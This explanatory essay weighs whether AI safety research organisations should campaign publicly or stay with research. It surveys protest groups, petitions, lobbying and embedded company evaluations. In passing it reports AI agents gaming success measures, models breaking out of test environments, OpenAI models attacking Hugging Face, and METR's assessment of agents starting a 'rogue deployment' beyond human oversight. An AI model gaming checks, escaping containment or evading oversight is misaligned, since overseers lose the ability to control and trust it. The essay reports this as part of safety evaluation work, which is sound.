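# Public Outreach or Research: How Technical AI Safety Organisations Should Divide Their Effort

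## The choice and the organisations that face it

Technical AI safety organisations operate outside the AI companies and began by researching how to make AI systems safe or how to measure their dangers. The best known are American non-profits that depend on donations. For most of their history, their leaders wrote for other researchers and a few officials and company staff. Since 2023 the organisations have had to decide how much money and staff time to devote to persuading the public that advanced AI is dangerous, and how much of their reputation to risk on it. People who believe advanced AI is dangerous disagree about this decision, and some have fallen out over it.

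### What the organisations do, and why

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a clear example of this work. Its staff study AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, and measure what they can do, from suggesting a small edit to a program to conducting AI research without human help. More recently, they have also looked for ways to tell whether an agent might do something no human intended, and whether anybody could detect and contain it. METR publishes its results and uses the same methods in evaluations and incident investigations with AI developers. It also prototyped a scheme under which a developer strengthens its safeguards as its models' measured abilities grow, and many developers have since adopted policies of this kind.

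Other researchers work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Redwood Research staff combine technical research with what they call strategic advising. In *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, the Center for AI Safety lists CheatBench among its recent papers. This September 2026 test checks whether agents game the measure of success instead of doing the task.

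The underlying worry is loss of control. METR's staff argue that AI systems will probably at some point be able to do most of what humans can do, and that humanity could lose control of systems that are more capable than people and pursue goals in conflict with theirs. This could happen even if nobody wanted it, because decision-makers might not see the danger, might fail to coordinate if they did, or might have too little time to respond once it was obvious. So the world needs early warnings backed by evidence, and independent institutions that can check what developers do. METR has removed the discovery of new cybersecurity flaws from its list of things AI would one day do, because AI systems now do it.

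The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is more than twenty years old, has much the same worry but reaches a harsher conclusion. Its leaders hold that the companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human, before anyone solves alignment, and that "the default outcome is human extinction". They think the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone has solved alignment. A good part of the disagreement about outreach is over whether the world lacks evidence, which researchers can supply, or the political will to stop, which another paper will do little to create.

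### Activities that go by the name of outreach

Public outreach is any effort to inform or persuade people outside the expert and policy world. Mobilisation is outreach that asks people to act together, by protesting, petitioning, voting or contacting their representatives. These terms cover activities that differ in audience, cost and risk, so an organisation with good reason to avoid one activity may have no good reason to avoid another.

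A book or a long video reaches people who chose to spend hours on it. Making one takes up the time of those who know the subject best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for example, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. Authors have to stand by their argument, but they control every word of it. Advertising takes money rather than experts' time, and it reaches people who did not choose to see it. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that the campaign group ControlAI hired a blimp to fly over the AI Safety Summit in 2023. An advertisement has room for a claim but little for the reasons behind it, which is awkward for an organisation whose reputation depends on its reasoning.

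An open letter takes little work beyond drafting it and checking the names. Its organisers hope that eminent signatories will impress journalists and officials, and those signatories share the risk. A petition depends on the number of people who sign. The organisers of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, an autumn 2026 petition for a global slowdown, recruited video creators with more than 300 million subscribers. They ask signatories for their postcodes so that they can send each signature to the person's representative, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators' reasons for signing range from AI models that broke out of a test environment to misinformation and environmental protection. A research body that gathers signatures this way lends its name to arguments that its staff might not make.

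Street protest takes little money but a lot of volunteers' time, and organisers have little control over who associates with them. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the suspect had posted 34 messages on a public chat server of the protest group PauseAI. The group said that he had never been a member and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, still had to answer questions about him in a week that she had set aside for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. A research body can run into similar trouble without holding a protest. Transformer reports that in 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired a podcast host as director of public engagement and quickly parted with him after it emerged that he had once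 called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks.

Lobbying includes both direct briefings and grassroots campaigns. When a staff member briefs a legislator, the audience is the policy world, so the briefing is not public outreach under the definition above. ControlAI reports in *Superintelligent AI* that its staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. These meetings mostly take skilled staff time and attract little attention. Grassroots lobbying, by contrast, is mobilisation. PauseAI US trains volunteers to collect petitions and meet their own representatives in person, and it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states.

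Activists distinguish between seeking change through officials, experts and company staff (the inside game) and seeking it through public pressure (the outside game). Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, describes a movement that had worked mostly inside, through safety jobs at the AI companies, posts in government and think tanks. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) adds that people in the field were cautious about campaigning because they worried about whether others would take them seriously. In practice the two games mix. Transformer considers the strategy of ControlAI, which holds no demonstrations, closer to the inside game. Yet ControlAI partly credits its support from over 125 British lawmakers to the thousands of messages the public has sent them.

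### From research only to open campaigning

In August 2017 a blogger asked whether efforts to make AI safe should include public outreach, and wrote up the replies in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*. The predominant view among people working on AI safety, the blogger found, was that only research was useful at that stage and that even outreach to elites should wait. The replies gave several reasons:

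- Nobody knew how to make AI safe, so there was nothing definite to ask governments for.
- Regulation could tie the hands of ethical developers and leave the field to worse ones.
- The problems lay almost entirely in the future, so that working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900.

The blogger was only partly persuaded, arguing that governments could already encourage the main developers to coordinate and could build up institutions for later use. The blogger accepted that confrontational outreach might well polarise people, but saw no reason why careful and friendly outreach should.

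This is one person's account of a few conversations, not a survey, but it fits MIRI's own chronology, which for 2013 to 2018 consists of foundational mathematics and workshops for researchers. Two of the reasons were bound to weaken with time. The comparison with 1900 holds only while the technology is far off, and the lack of anything to ask for proved avoidable, since a person can ask for a halt without knowing how to make AI safe. The worry that regulation would bind only the scrupulous does not weaken with time.

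MIRI's staff write that the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk. Two public texts followed within months. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The labs and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later passed 31,000.

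The second text, which the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, in which the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and a succinct statement might open up discussion.

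The March open letter contained a demand that AI labs pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The May statement, also an open letter, contained no demand, so the people who ran the labs could sign it without committing to any change in their work. It made the idea of extinction risk more respectable than any petition could have.

Groups that did seek commitments soon appeared. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, taking the name from the March letter. PauseAI's *About Us* lists a first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and, a year later, coordinated protests in thirteen countries. ControlAI also began in 2023, as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture. In 2024, two former PauseAI participants who wanted to break the law in non-violent protest, which PauseAI did not allow, started Stop AI.

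The number of groups has grown more clearly than the size of their protests. PauseAI UK's organiser writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that its largest protest had once drawn fewer than 50 people, and that it has since helped to organise the largest AI protest in the world. But on 20 October 2026, when activists held walkouts across 50 American cities and campuses, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). The organiser that day was Irreplaceable, a two-month-old non-profit whose founders came from climate activism, civil rights organisations and national labour unions. Older groups have been seeking similar allies. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI alongside teachers' and actors' unions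 and Christian organisations. So if a research organisation stays out of campaigning in late 2026, other groups will still be protesting, which would not have been the case in 2017.

### The organisations in late 2026

The main organisations range roughly from research only, at the top of the table, to campaigning only, at the bottom. The Future of Life Institute's *About us* describes a staff of more than 20, most of them in policy, outreach and grantmaking, which puts it nearer the campaigning end than its scientific connections might suggest.

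| Organisation | What it does |
|---|---|
| METR | measures what AI agents can do and publishes the evidence |
| Redwood Research | does technical research and gives strategic advice |
| Center for AI Safety | does research, trains newcomers and advocates safety standards |
| MIRI | argues to policymakers and the public for a halt, and researches how governments could enforce one |
| Future of Life Institute | works on policy and outreach, and makes grants |
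| ControlAI | informs the public, helps people contact representatives and briefs lawmakers |
| PauseAI | organises volunteers and lawful protests for a pause |
| Stop AI | uses non-violent civil resistance to seek a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI |

The line between research and outreach is less clear in practice. The Center for AI Safety published CheatBench on 28 September 2026, and about two weeks later *AISN #83*, an issue of its newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), presented Team Human to readers as "a public movement". The Center was therefore backing a mass petition while also doing technical measurement. Funding crosses the line too. Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. METR, at the research end, publishes for the public as well as for governments and companies, though it does not ask the public to do anything.

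Only the first four bodies in the table are technical AI safety organisations, so the choice between outreach and research is theirs. The other four are relevant because they already do the campaigning that a research body might take up, support from a distance or leave alone.

The leaders, funders and critics of technical AI safety organisations give three main answers to how these organisations should divide their effort. Some think that only public pressure can slow AI companies in time, and that research organisations should put a large share of their effort and reputation into mobilising it. Others think these organisations should stick to research and expert advice, because few others can do that work and campaigning could undermine the trust that makes their advice useful. A third group wants separate organisations to do the two kinds of work, so that campaigners can push as hard as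 they like without researchers being held responsible for them.

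## The case for mobilising the public

Supporters of mobilisation argue that politicians may need public pressure before they act, even when they are already convinced. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes treat her answer as typical in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes runs PauseAI's international organisation, which is separate from PauseAI US. They argue that a good briefing can convince a legislator and still change nothing, because to act she would have to fight an industry that her own government is courting, and none of her voters are asking her to. They think a better briefing would not solve this problem, though six months of letters from constituents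 might.

In this account, the letters need not be well written, because the experts make the argument. The letters only show that many voters care enough to write and may remember the issue at the next election. Da Rui and Fournes draw on Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who held that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment.

Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that outreach needs to raise the issue's salience, the weight people give it against other issues, more than it needs to change minds. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet very important to them. Wiblin thinks the American government could stop the race with little difficulty if that became its top priority, because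 only a few thousand experts could build superintelligence, and the machines they need come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations.

The AI industry's political spending is another reason to mobilise the public. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums), launched in August 2025 to support candidates friendly to the industry. Transformer put its initial funding at more than $100 million. By spring 2026 the network claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, although it had formally reported closer to $75 million. Research organisations that depend on donations are unlikely to win a private lobbying contest against a network with that much money. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the AI safety cause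 will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with constituencies that have power of their own.

Campaigners also point out how easily governments have undone what insiders won. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some transparency from AI developers, and President Trump rescinded it. Safety advocates inside regulatory bodies championed testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024, and the EU then moved to weaken and delay parts of it. In California, a 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits from the developers of the largest models. Large AI companies fought it and the governor vetoed it. Some campaigners conclude that the industry will oppose even modest requests, so they may as well ask for what they want.

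These reversals only partly support the campaigners' case. Any president can cancel a predecessor's executive order, however popular it is. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Transformer counts among the insiders' successes, is still running. Gains won by popular movements can also be reversed. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US lists the American prohibition of alcohol among advocacy's achievements, but it lasted only from 1920 to 1933. Bricmont's reply is a single example, and a politician who asks campaigners for more public support may be describing a real obstacle or politely declining. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without strong public pressure, but they argue that companies and states have far stronger reasons to keep developing AI.

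### The comparison with animal advocacy

Elmore came to AI from the animal movement, and in 2023 she argued that people working on AI safety were using only half of the available methods. Some of them had told her they would rather have "a Humane League for AI", meaning a group that negotiates reforms with companies, than public protests. Elmore replied that the Humane League, an animal welfare group known for winning such reforms, also holds protests. It works alongside more radical groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose activists have broken into factory farms at night to film the animals and take some away. She argued that meat companies accept voluntary welfare standards when the alternative looks worse.

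Elmore applied the same reasoning to technical work. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, depended on AI companies for access to their newest models and had to worry that they might refuse. Elmore suggested that under enough public pressure, the companies would ask for evaluations themselves to satisfy the public and the government. This part of her case should interest a research organisation most, because public pressure could then improve the conditions for research itself.

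An animal campaigner who had worked for a ban on fur farming replied to her, pointing out a weakness in the comparison. Sympathetic acquaintances often told the campaigner that they disliked the movement's tactics, such as spilling paint on fur coats, even though the campaigner's own organisation had never done anything like that.

It is also unclear what researchers should do if Elmore is right. She argues that advocacy has the advantage of costing little and drawing on different skills, so it can recruit entirely new people and need not compete with alignment research. That gives a research organisation good reason to welcome campaigners, but little reason to turn its own staff into campaigners. New volunteers lack a reputation for knowing the subject. A research organisation could lend them its own, but losing that reputation would hurt it more than losing anything else.

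### How dangerous it is to involve the public

Some people accept most of this but would still rather not mobilise the public, because they cannot predict what it would demand. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI forecasting researcher Katja Grace (2026) rejects this picture of the public as a "wild and crazy god" whom campaigners might wake with wildly varying results.

Two of Grace's other judgements make this position easier to hold, because they imply that a public that goes too far would do limited harm. She thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules will very often just slow development, which she wants anyway. She also sees little risk that a society which stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, since people are not going to forget about the technology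 if it is so good.

They are less reassuring about a public that aims at the wrong thing, for example one that gets angry about the water data centres use and ignores the training of more capable models. Anton Leicht, the best-known critic of building a movement, expects something like this. Elmore herself worries about party politics. In her nightmare scenario, Trump says he wants to "Pause AI", and overnight his opponents start siding with the accelerationists. She admitted that campaigns could do little to prevent this beyond building a politically broad coalition, but thought AI would become a partisan issue with or without them.

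One of her readers asked whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May 2023 if protests for a pause had begun six months earlier. Nobody can know, but the statement carried weight because people inside the industry signed it, and protesters outside their offices could well have made them more reluctant to do so.

### The democratic argument

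Another argument for outreach, which holds whether or not outreach works, is that if companies are taking a risk with everybody's life, everybody has a claim to know about it and to have a say. MIRI's chief executive appealed to this idea when the institute launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, saying that the public "never agreed to the risks" of the companies' race (quoted by the forum contributor rcc, 2026, in *rcc's Shortform*). Elmore also feels that keeping warnings from the public would be wrong, except for researchers who were on course to solve the problem themselves in a way that required secrecy.

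*We should have focused on AI risk communication for public* argues that hardly anyone is preparing the public for the risks of AI. The AI companies are closest to those risks, but what they publish about them is mostly for regulators and business partners.

The usual objection to public control of AI is that most people know too little about AI to govern it. Defenders reply that public control is partly meant to check those who hold power, and that this check is useful even when the public knows less than the people it checks.

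The democratic argument makes a clearer case for informing people than for mobilising them. A research organisation that publishes its findings in plain language and answers questions about them meets much of the obligation without organising marches. People who are given a say may also choose to go ahead with AI. Another of Elmore's readers pointed to Ipsos polling in which Americans were among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI products. Elmore answered that she was concentrating on the United States because it would lead on policy. That is a fair point about tactics, but if exposure to a risk entitles people to a say, people in more optimistic countries have the same right to one, and they might vote to go ahead.

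### Whether the message is simple enough

A mass campaign needs a message that strangers can grasp quickly. Elmore rejected "Align AI" because alignment takes too long to explain and small misunderstandings could lead to bad policy. She rejected "Regulate AI" because it could mean almost anything. She thought "Pause AI" was hard to misread in a harmful way. Da Rui and Fournes see the pause as a means and would exchange it for a better one, but they say a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of options.

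Hedging may also backfire with politicians. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes a bill that its supporters saw as a response to the threat of extinction, but that politicians thought was meant to protect established companies from competitors. In this account, the politicians' mistake was natural because requirements such as annual reports seemed too mild to come from people who expected everyone to die. A friend of the writer saw the same events as support for the opposite view.

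The demand is simple, but the reasoning behind it is harder to convey. MIRI's advertisement, rcc complained, appeals to viewers' horror at human extinction, which nobody needs to be persuaded of, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without defining it or explaining why it would kill anyone. A commenter replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard the idea that AI could be deadly. Akshyae Singh, who trains video creators to talk about AI risk, told Transformer that people without technical knowledge, including Singh's own parents, follow the argument when someone explains it.

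People can understand the argument that AI threatens human survival without making it a priority. In a 2025 poll that Transformer cites, extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's essay, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI. Evidently, many people will support a pause for reasons that have little to do with the organisers' reasons.

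Whether that is a problem depends on how well the demand keeps such people together. In a 2025 report on AI activism, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described most advocacy on AI as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", and argued that social movements may suit a technology that develops quickly and unpredictably. Cathy Rogers, a co-author of the report, told Transformer that climate groups can use very different methods because they all want less heating. She was unsure whether Hollywood writers, neighbours of data centres and extinction researchers could ever agree on one goal, though she thought regular meetings might help.

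A pause is the obvious candidate. PauseAI organised its London march in February 2026 jointly with groups concerned about AI's present harms. Da Rui and Fournes report that at the assembly afterwards, people who had come because of those harms chose the pause of their own accord. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the organisers and concerns people who had just marched with them. Elmore has claimed that a pause would address all of AI's harms, or at least keep the existing ones from getting worse. This seems too strong, because a halt to training new models would leave the current ones in use, and employers could go on replacing staff with them. A union that joined to protect its members' jobs might gain very little.

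The policy is also more complicated than the slogan can convey. Elmore proposes a global and indefinite moratorium on the most capable models until it is safe to proceed, and she acknowledges one major potential danger, which researchers call hardware overhang. If governments limited the computing power developers could use while training methods kept improving, the first large training run after the limit ended could produce a sudden and unpredictable jump in ability. One remedy would be to raise the limit in small scheduled steps. Elmore still expects a pause to do more good than harm.

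### Whether small protests grow

Elmore has defended small demonstrations as the only way to get to big ones. In an online exchange, a critic disagreed, citing personal experience of two campaigns, one for internet freedom and one against a railway station in Germany. Both went more or less directly to large crowds, without months of small protests first, and the crowds grew for about a month and then shrank. The critic thought that media coverage and online discussion usually come first, and that a protest movement that has not grown substantially for many months is unlikely to start doing so.

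Others answered that the German crowds grew out of the region's long history of environmental protest. One of them compared countries after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Germany had a strong environmental movement and saw mass protests, while other countries got the same news and saw almost none. This is a better argument than Elmore's original one. It gives small groups a reason to exist even if they never grow steadily, since they may allow a crowd to form after a shock.

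Attendance so far doesn't fully support either side. A handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest in May 2023, and 300 came to the London march in February 2026. Elmore said during the exchange that turnout in San Francisco had stayed at about 25 to 40 while the number of cities with protests rose. In March 2026, other organisers led a rally in San Francisco that drew somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

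Da Rui and Fournes expect a movement to grow both steadily and through what Mark and Paul Engler call a moment of the whirlwind, when an event draws in far more people than the movement's regular members and briefly makes the politically impossible possible. Only an organisation that already exists can use such a moment. Something like this happened on 9 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) records that his post had 170 million views within days. Yet the October walkouts, six weeks later, drew only about two dozen people to OpenAI's office.

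Research that da Rui and Fournes themselves cite may explain the gap. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign that recruited volunteers for dangerous civil rights work in Mississippi. All the applicants he compared believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely than those who withdrew to know other participants and to have organised before. If AI protests recruit in the same way, a post can reach an enormous audience without raising attendance. Some people who took notice in September may have signed petitions instead. Da Rui and Fournes could also say that the movement was not ready, but they could say that after any missed opportunity, which makes the theory hard to test.

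Small protests could also do harm. *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* warns that they would introduce most people to the issue through "crazy fringe protestors" and so sabotage later attempts at persuasion. Elmore called such fears baseless. Neither side had data on how passers-by react.

### The example of abolition

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. He told Transformer that it changed public opinion very quickly, even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to end. A few people, including former slaves, lawyers, members of Parliament and religious leaders, started the campaign and tried to persuade legislators and the public at the same time.

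The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI in one respect, because a campaign against extinction defends everyone who joins it. Most British abolitionists were campaigning for other people, and da Rui and Fournes note that such movements have tended to do worse than those whose members defend their own interests. But an AI campaign has no equivalent of the former slaves who could testify to what had been done to them, because the catastrophe it warns of has not happened. Miller, like Elmore, also chose only from movements that won, so the comparison can't show how often such movements fail.

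Time is the greater difficulty. Campaigners founded the Committee for the Abolition of the Slave Trade in 1787, Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and ending slavery itself took about three more decades. Those laws came too late for a great many people but still helped those who came after, whereas a pause that came after humans had lost control of AI would help nobody. Miller's claim about speed concerns public opinion, but it was getting a ban through Parliament that took the abolitionists twenty years. Opinion on AI has already moved a long way. Within about a week of the March 2023 open letter, YouGov found between 58% and 61% of Americans in favour of a pause, though a repeat by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51%.

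## The case for staying with research and expert advice

Polls found support for slowing AI before anyone had built a movement to demand it, and some people would rather not build one. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht argues that AI safety has both genuine public support and high standing among experts. He thinks building a popular movement would endanger both, and he advises funders to dissociate themselves from such efforts and credible organisations to keep out of them.

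### Demands that go out of date

Leicht argues that people commit to a movement's vague idea and its specific demand, and judge the movement by its progress on the demand. If the leaders change the demand, some followers feel betrayed and the movement may split. This is a problem for AI safety because researchers know little about which policies would help, and the answer changes with the technology. It depends, for instance, on how good Chinese models are and on whether developers use their computing power to train models or to run them. Leicht thinks a movement founded on a pause at the level of GPT-4, roughly what the March 2023 letter asked for, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025, as would one founded on a limit of about 10^25 arithmetic operations per training run.

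He draws a comparison with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy but could not unite them behind another. He sees no AI policy big enough to do the same. Safety groups were mostly requesting transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, which are too small to rally anyone.

This was a fair description of most policy organisations in 2025, but PauseAI and MIRI ask for a halt, a demand about as simple as leaving the EU. The details of a halt would have to change with the technology, but British voters did not settle the details of leaving the EU either, and politicians argued over them for years. A movement could hold to its goal and leave the thresholds to people who study them. This would make the vagueness manageable, though it would give legislators a lot of discretion.

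Leicht worries that a legislator who wants credit from voters can pass any bill that looks like AI regulation. The harder it is to connect a particular policy with what the movement wants, the less reason she has to choose one that makes AI safer. Katja Grace would be less concerned, because she expects even badly designed rules to slow AI down.

Campaigners also need to know whether they are succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths on the roads, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI is falling. Some apparent victories might even do harm, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

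Research might give campaigners part of the measure of progress they lack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A series of these judgements would be too complex for a slogan, but campaigners could use it to see whether the risk was rising or falling, provided they believed METR.

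### Capture and astroturfing

Most people who support AI regulation are not thinking about loss of control, so Leicht expects a movement to recruit through worries about jobs, the environment and inequality, and through dislike of technology companies. Those grievances are more useful to politicians than worries about loss of control, especially before what he expects to be a populist American election in 2028. If the movement's leaders can't tell members what to do next about extinction, people with other causes will propose their own actions and gradually take over the agenda, a process called movement capture.

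Leicht grants that message discipline can prevent it, but he doubts that the case for AI safety is simple enough to keep people on message. At PauseAI's London assembly, people who had marched about other harms chose a pause, which is a small piece of evidence against him. The danger is also narrower for a research organisation than for the movement, because new recruits to the movement do not normally get a vote on the organisation's board. But if the organisation helped to found the movement, people may keep associating it with whatever the movement later demands.

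Leicht also worries that organising by safety groups could discredit the public support that already exists. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits popular opposition, voiced by the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, that senators believed was genuine. If safety groups had spent the months before the vote organising the populist right, he argues, supporters of the moratorium could have traced the opposition to groups with an agenda and dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign posing as a spontaneous one. PauseAI did take part, but Leicht thinks it escaped that charge only because its contribution was so small beside Bannon's.

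One critic of building a movement argues that activists whom a funder has recruited and placed are a poor sign of what the wider public thinks. Advocates of a movement have told him that votes count no matter who stirred up the voters. He answers that politicians treat 5,000 activists as a sign of what many more people think, and are not after the activists' own votes.

The argument that sponsored outreach makes public concern look bought is persuasive about calls and letters, but less so about public opinion as a whole. YouGov found majority support for a pause in AI development before PauseAI existed, so PauseAI's funders can't have bought that support. But the poll doesn't show how much people care about the issue. Calls and letters are better evidence of that, and a sponsored campaign would make them less credible.

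### The effect of an audience on the speaker

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research discusses how campaigning affects campaigners' own thinking. By "radicals" he means people who advocate burdensome restrictions on AI development, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI. "Moderates" look for precautions that AI companies could take on a small budget, and try to get the companies to increase that budget a little.

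As a moderate, Shlegeris spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know the subject well. They notice when he bluffs and attack the weak steps in his arguments, and he expects some of these conversations to change his mind. He also makes specific requests and can see what people do about them. Radicals try to persuade politicians and ordinary citizens, who mostly know little about the subject and will not listen until somebody catches their attention. Radicals therefore focus on what is striking and have little reason to add caveats. They also have to get along with allies who share their demand for unrelated reasons. Shlegeris thinks these conditions have a large effect on how people think, and that people who work on radical policy change often become sloppy and repeat slogans.

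Shlegeris doesn't claim that this makes the moderates' strategy right. He is enthusiastic about many radical projects and attributes part of the difference to specialisation. One reader, who had left machine learning to volunteer for PauseAI, objected that campaigners do study the companies. The reader cited a recent campaign about specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, whose organisers had considered how the staff would feel. But the same reader admitted struggling to have a real two-way conversation with people at the leading companies, which somewhat supports Shlegeris's view.

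Yudkowsky replied that moderates face their own pressure, which is to believe whatever sounds reasonable. He gave two examples from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work: a forecast that put the median date for human-level AI at 2050, and Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe. He thought people whom the moderates considered extreme could see at the time that both were badly wrong. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had misdescribed one of Carlsmith's assumptions, and he accepted the correction. Shlegeris values informed audiences for exchanges like this one.

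Another participant in the discussion distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate methods, and a person can certainly have one without the other. Shlegeris's essay describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world". But he wrote that for a specialist forum, and he considers it an advantage of his work that he can say most of his sharper things privately. A legislator who hears only the request for a cheap precaution, and not the beliefs behind it, may misread it, as politicians did when they mistook a safety bill for a favour to established companies.

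*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* also argues that it is much harder to speak honestly and avoid demagoguery before a mass audience than before a small one. It argues that the issue is more likely to stay out of party politics if the audience is small. If one party adopted AI safety, the other would be harder to work with, and the adopting party would tend to ignore any concern that did not fit its ideology. The paper adds that officials have dealt with asteroids and biological weapons without any public demand.

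Those examples support the case less than they seem to, because no industry was spending heavily on elections to oppose asteroid defence. The writer also concedes that AI has become political anyway, and that climate activists have arguably built a successful popular movement around a risk that lies mainly in the future.

### Access to the companies

Research organisations have more to lose than they did when Leicht wrote, because some of their staff now work inside AI companies. Outside evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the paper, the problem arose much earlier in development. A test of the model alone also cannot show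 whether the developer's monitors cover every use of the model, or how staff respond to a warning.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like" access. Anthropic said that it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators would therefore see the information and share evidence and conclusions with the public. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives the number of METR staff as six and quotes the terms on redaction. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees.

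A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The fourth assessor is Transluce, a non-profit laboratory. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in unusual detail, and they are much tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

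| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team has them | six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment to the assessor | none | none, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the company may redact | narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | intellectual property and other non-public information |
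| Other limits | Anthropic has no veto over publication | no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor may say about redactions | whether it thinks them justified | whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

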